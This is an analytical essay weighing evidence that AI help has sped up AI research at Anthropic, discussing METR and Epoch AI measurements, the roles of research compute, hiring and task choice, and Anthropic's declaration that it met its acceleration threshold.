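1. Models improve through better software and through larger training runs. If the training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if software used to supply half of the progress, it now has to supply three times as much as before.
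2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments follows its old path, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts this at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the gain in labour might have to be about 10 times.

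In Jones's equation, the second step amounts to a λ of 0.5 for labour. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take 10 to 16 times the effort, even if improvements got no harder to find. So a large rise in effort with a much smaller rise in pace is roughly what we would expect from the Stockfish record.

### An earlier speed-up without much AI help

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI systems wrote much of the code. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. In January 2025, AI systems still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

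METR's measurements of task length show a similar change. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli reports that the length the best models could manage doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days, 1.5 times as fast. The confidence intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, are only a day apart. The comparison probably understates the change, because the longer period includes most of the shorter one. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven.

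| Measure | Change in pace around | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best model from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Task length, best model from any developer | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's index, models from all developers | October 2025 | 1.4 times |

The changes in 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning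 models.

This history weakens the case for extrapolating a constant pace, because the pace was already changing when people did most of the research. A near-doubling is also not, by itself, a sign of AI-run research, since a new training method could also have caused the later speed-up. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the gains from reasoning models. Any speed-up after October 2025 came on top of those gains.

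### Compute, staff and the choice of tasks

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Older evidence suggests a larger role for compute. One study that Tadepalli cites attributes only 46 percent of the growth in task length to software and the rest to compute.

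Compute for experiments is a stronger candidate than compute for training. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Those extra experiments need computers to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

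(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Under that split, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute for 36 percent, which together make up METR's 80 percent.

The split depends on how much extra research compute Anthropic could get. By Tadepalli's formula, for software progress to become three times as fast, labour would have to become about seven times as productive if research compute stayed on its old path, but only three times as productive if research compute also tripled relative to that path. Anthropic may have been able to afford that, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A tenfold increase in research compute to match a tenfold gain in labour productivity seems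 much less likely, because total compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. Anthropic would have had to take the rest from other uses, such as serving customers.

If the speed-up needed both AI labour and extra compute, a further surge in AI labour without more research compute would achieve less than the first did. One could still reasonably credit the whole gain so far to AI, since the extra compute was useful largely because AI had made experiments easy to set up.

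Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up, and one employee told METR it was probably the biggest. But staff numbers at leading AI companies were already growing quickly during METR's comparison period, and continuing to grow at the same rate wouldn't double the pace of progress. Hiring could explain much of the speed-up only if it had accelerated sharply or brought in unusually good researchers.

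The choice of tasks may matter more. METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Companies can also train models on tasks with clear answers, so progress on those tasks may speed up more than progress in general. Such tasks are only part of AI research, which also involves deciding which experiments are worth running.

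The 1.9-fold speed-up is also uncertain because of the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so an extra point may represent a larger improvement at one end of the scale than at the other. If a point near the top of Anthropic's index represented about half as much improvement as one lower down, the speed-up would disappear. If it represented more improvement than one lower down, the true speed-up would be larger. Anthropic's models are also close to perfect scores on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

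Each of these explanations may account for only part of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI help accounted for 44 percent of the increase, AI help would have raised the pace by 44 percent in about a year. If the pace became only 1.3 times as fast and AI help accounted for METR's 80 percent of the increase, it would have raised the pace by 24 percent. AI help has probably already made Anthropic's models improve noticeably faster, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it has doubled the pace.

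### Is the speed-up self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that productivity gains from automating AI research were still too small for self-sustaining acceleration, according to Chan and colleagues, though newer systems were probably approaching the level needed. METR's later assessment describes AI mainly as helping human researchers. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this might change soon.

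Cotra points out that AI help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it grows fast enough, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether that will happen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

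Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

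On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it doesn't independently confirm that AI has already doubled the pace.
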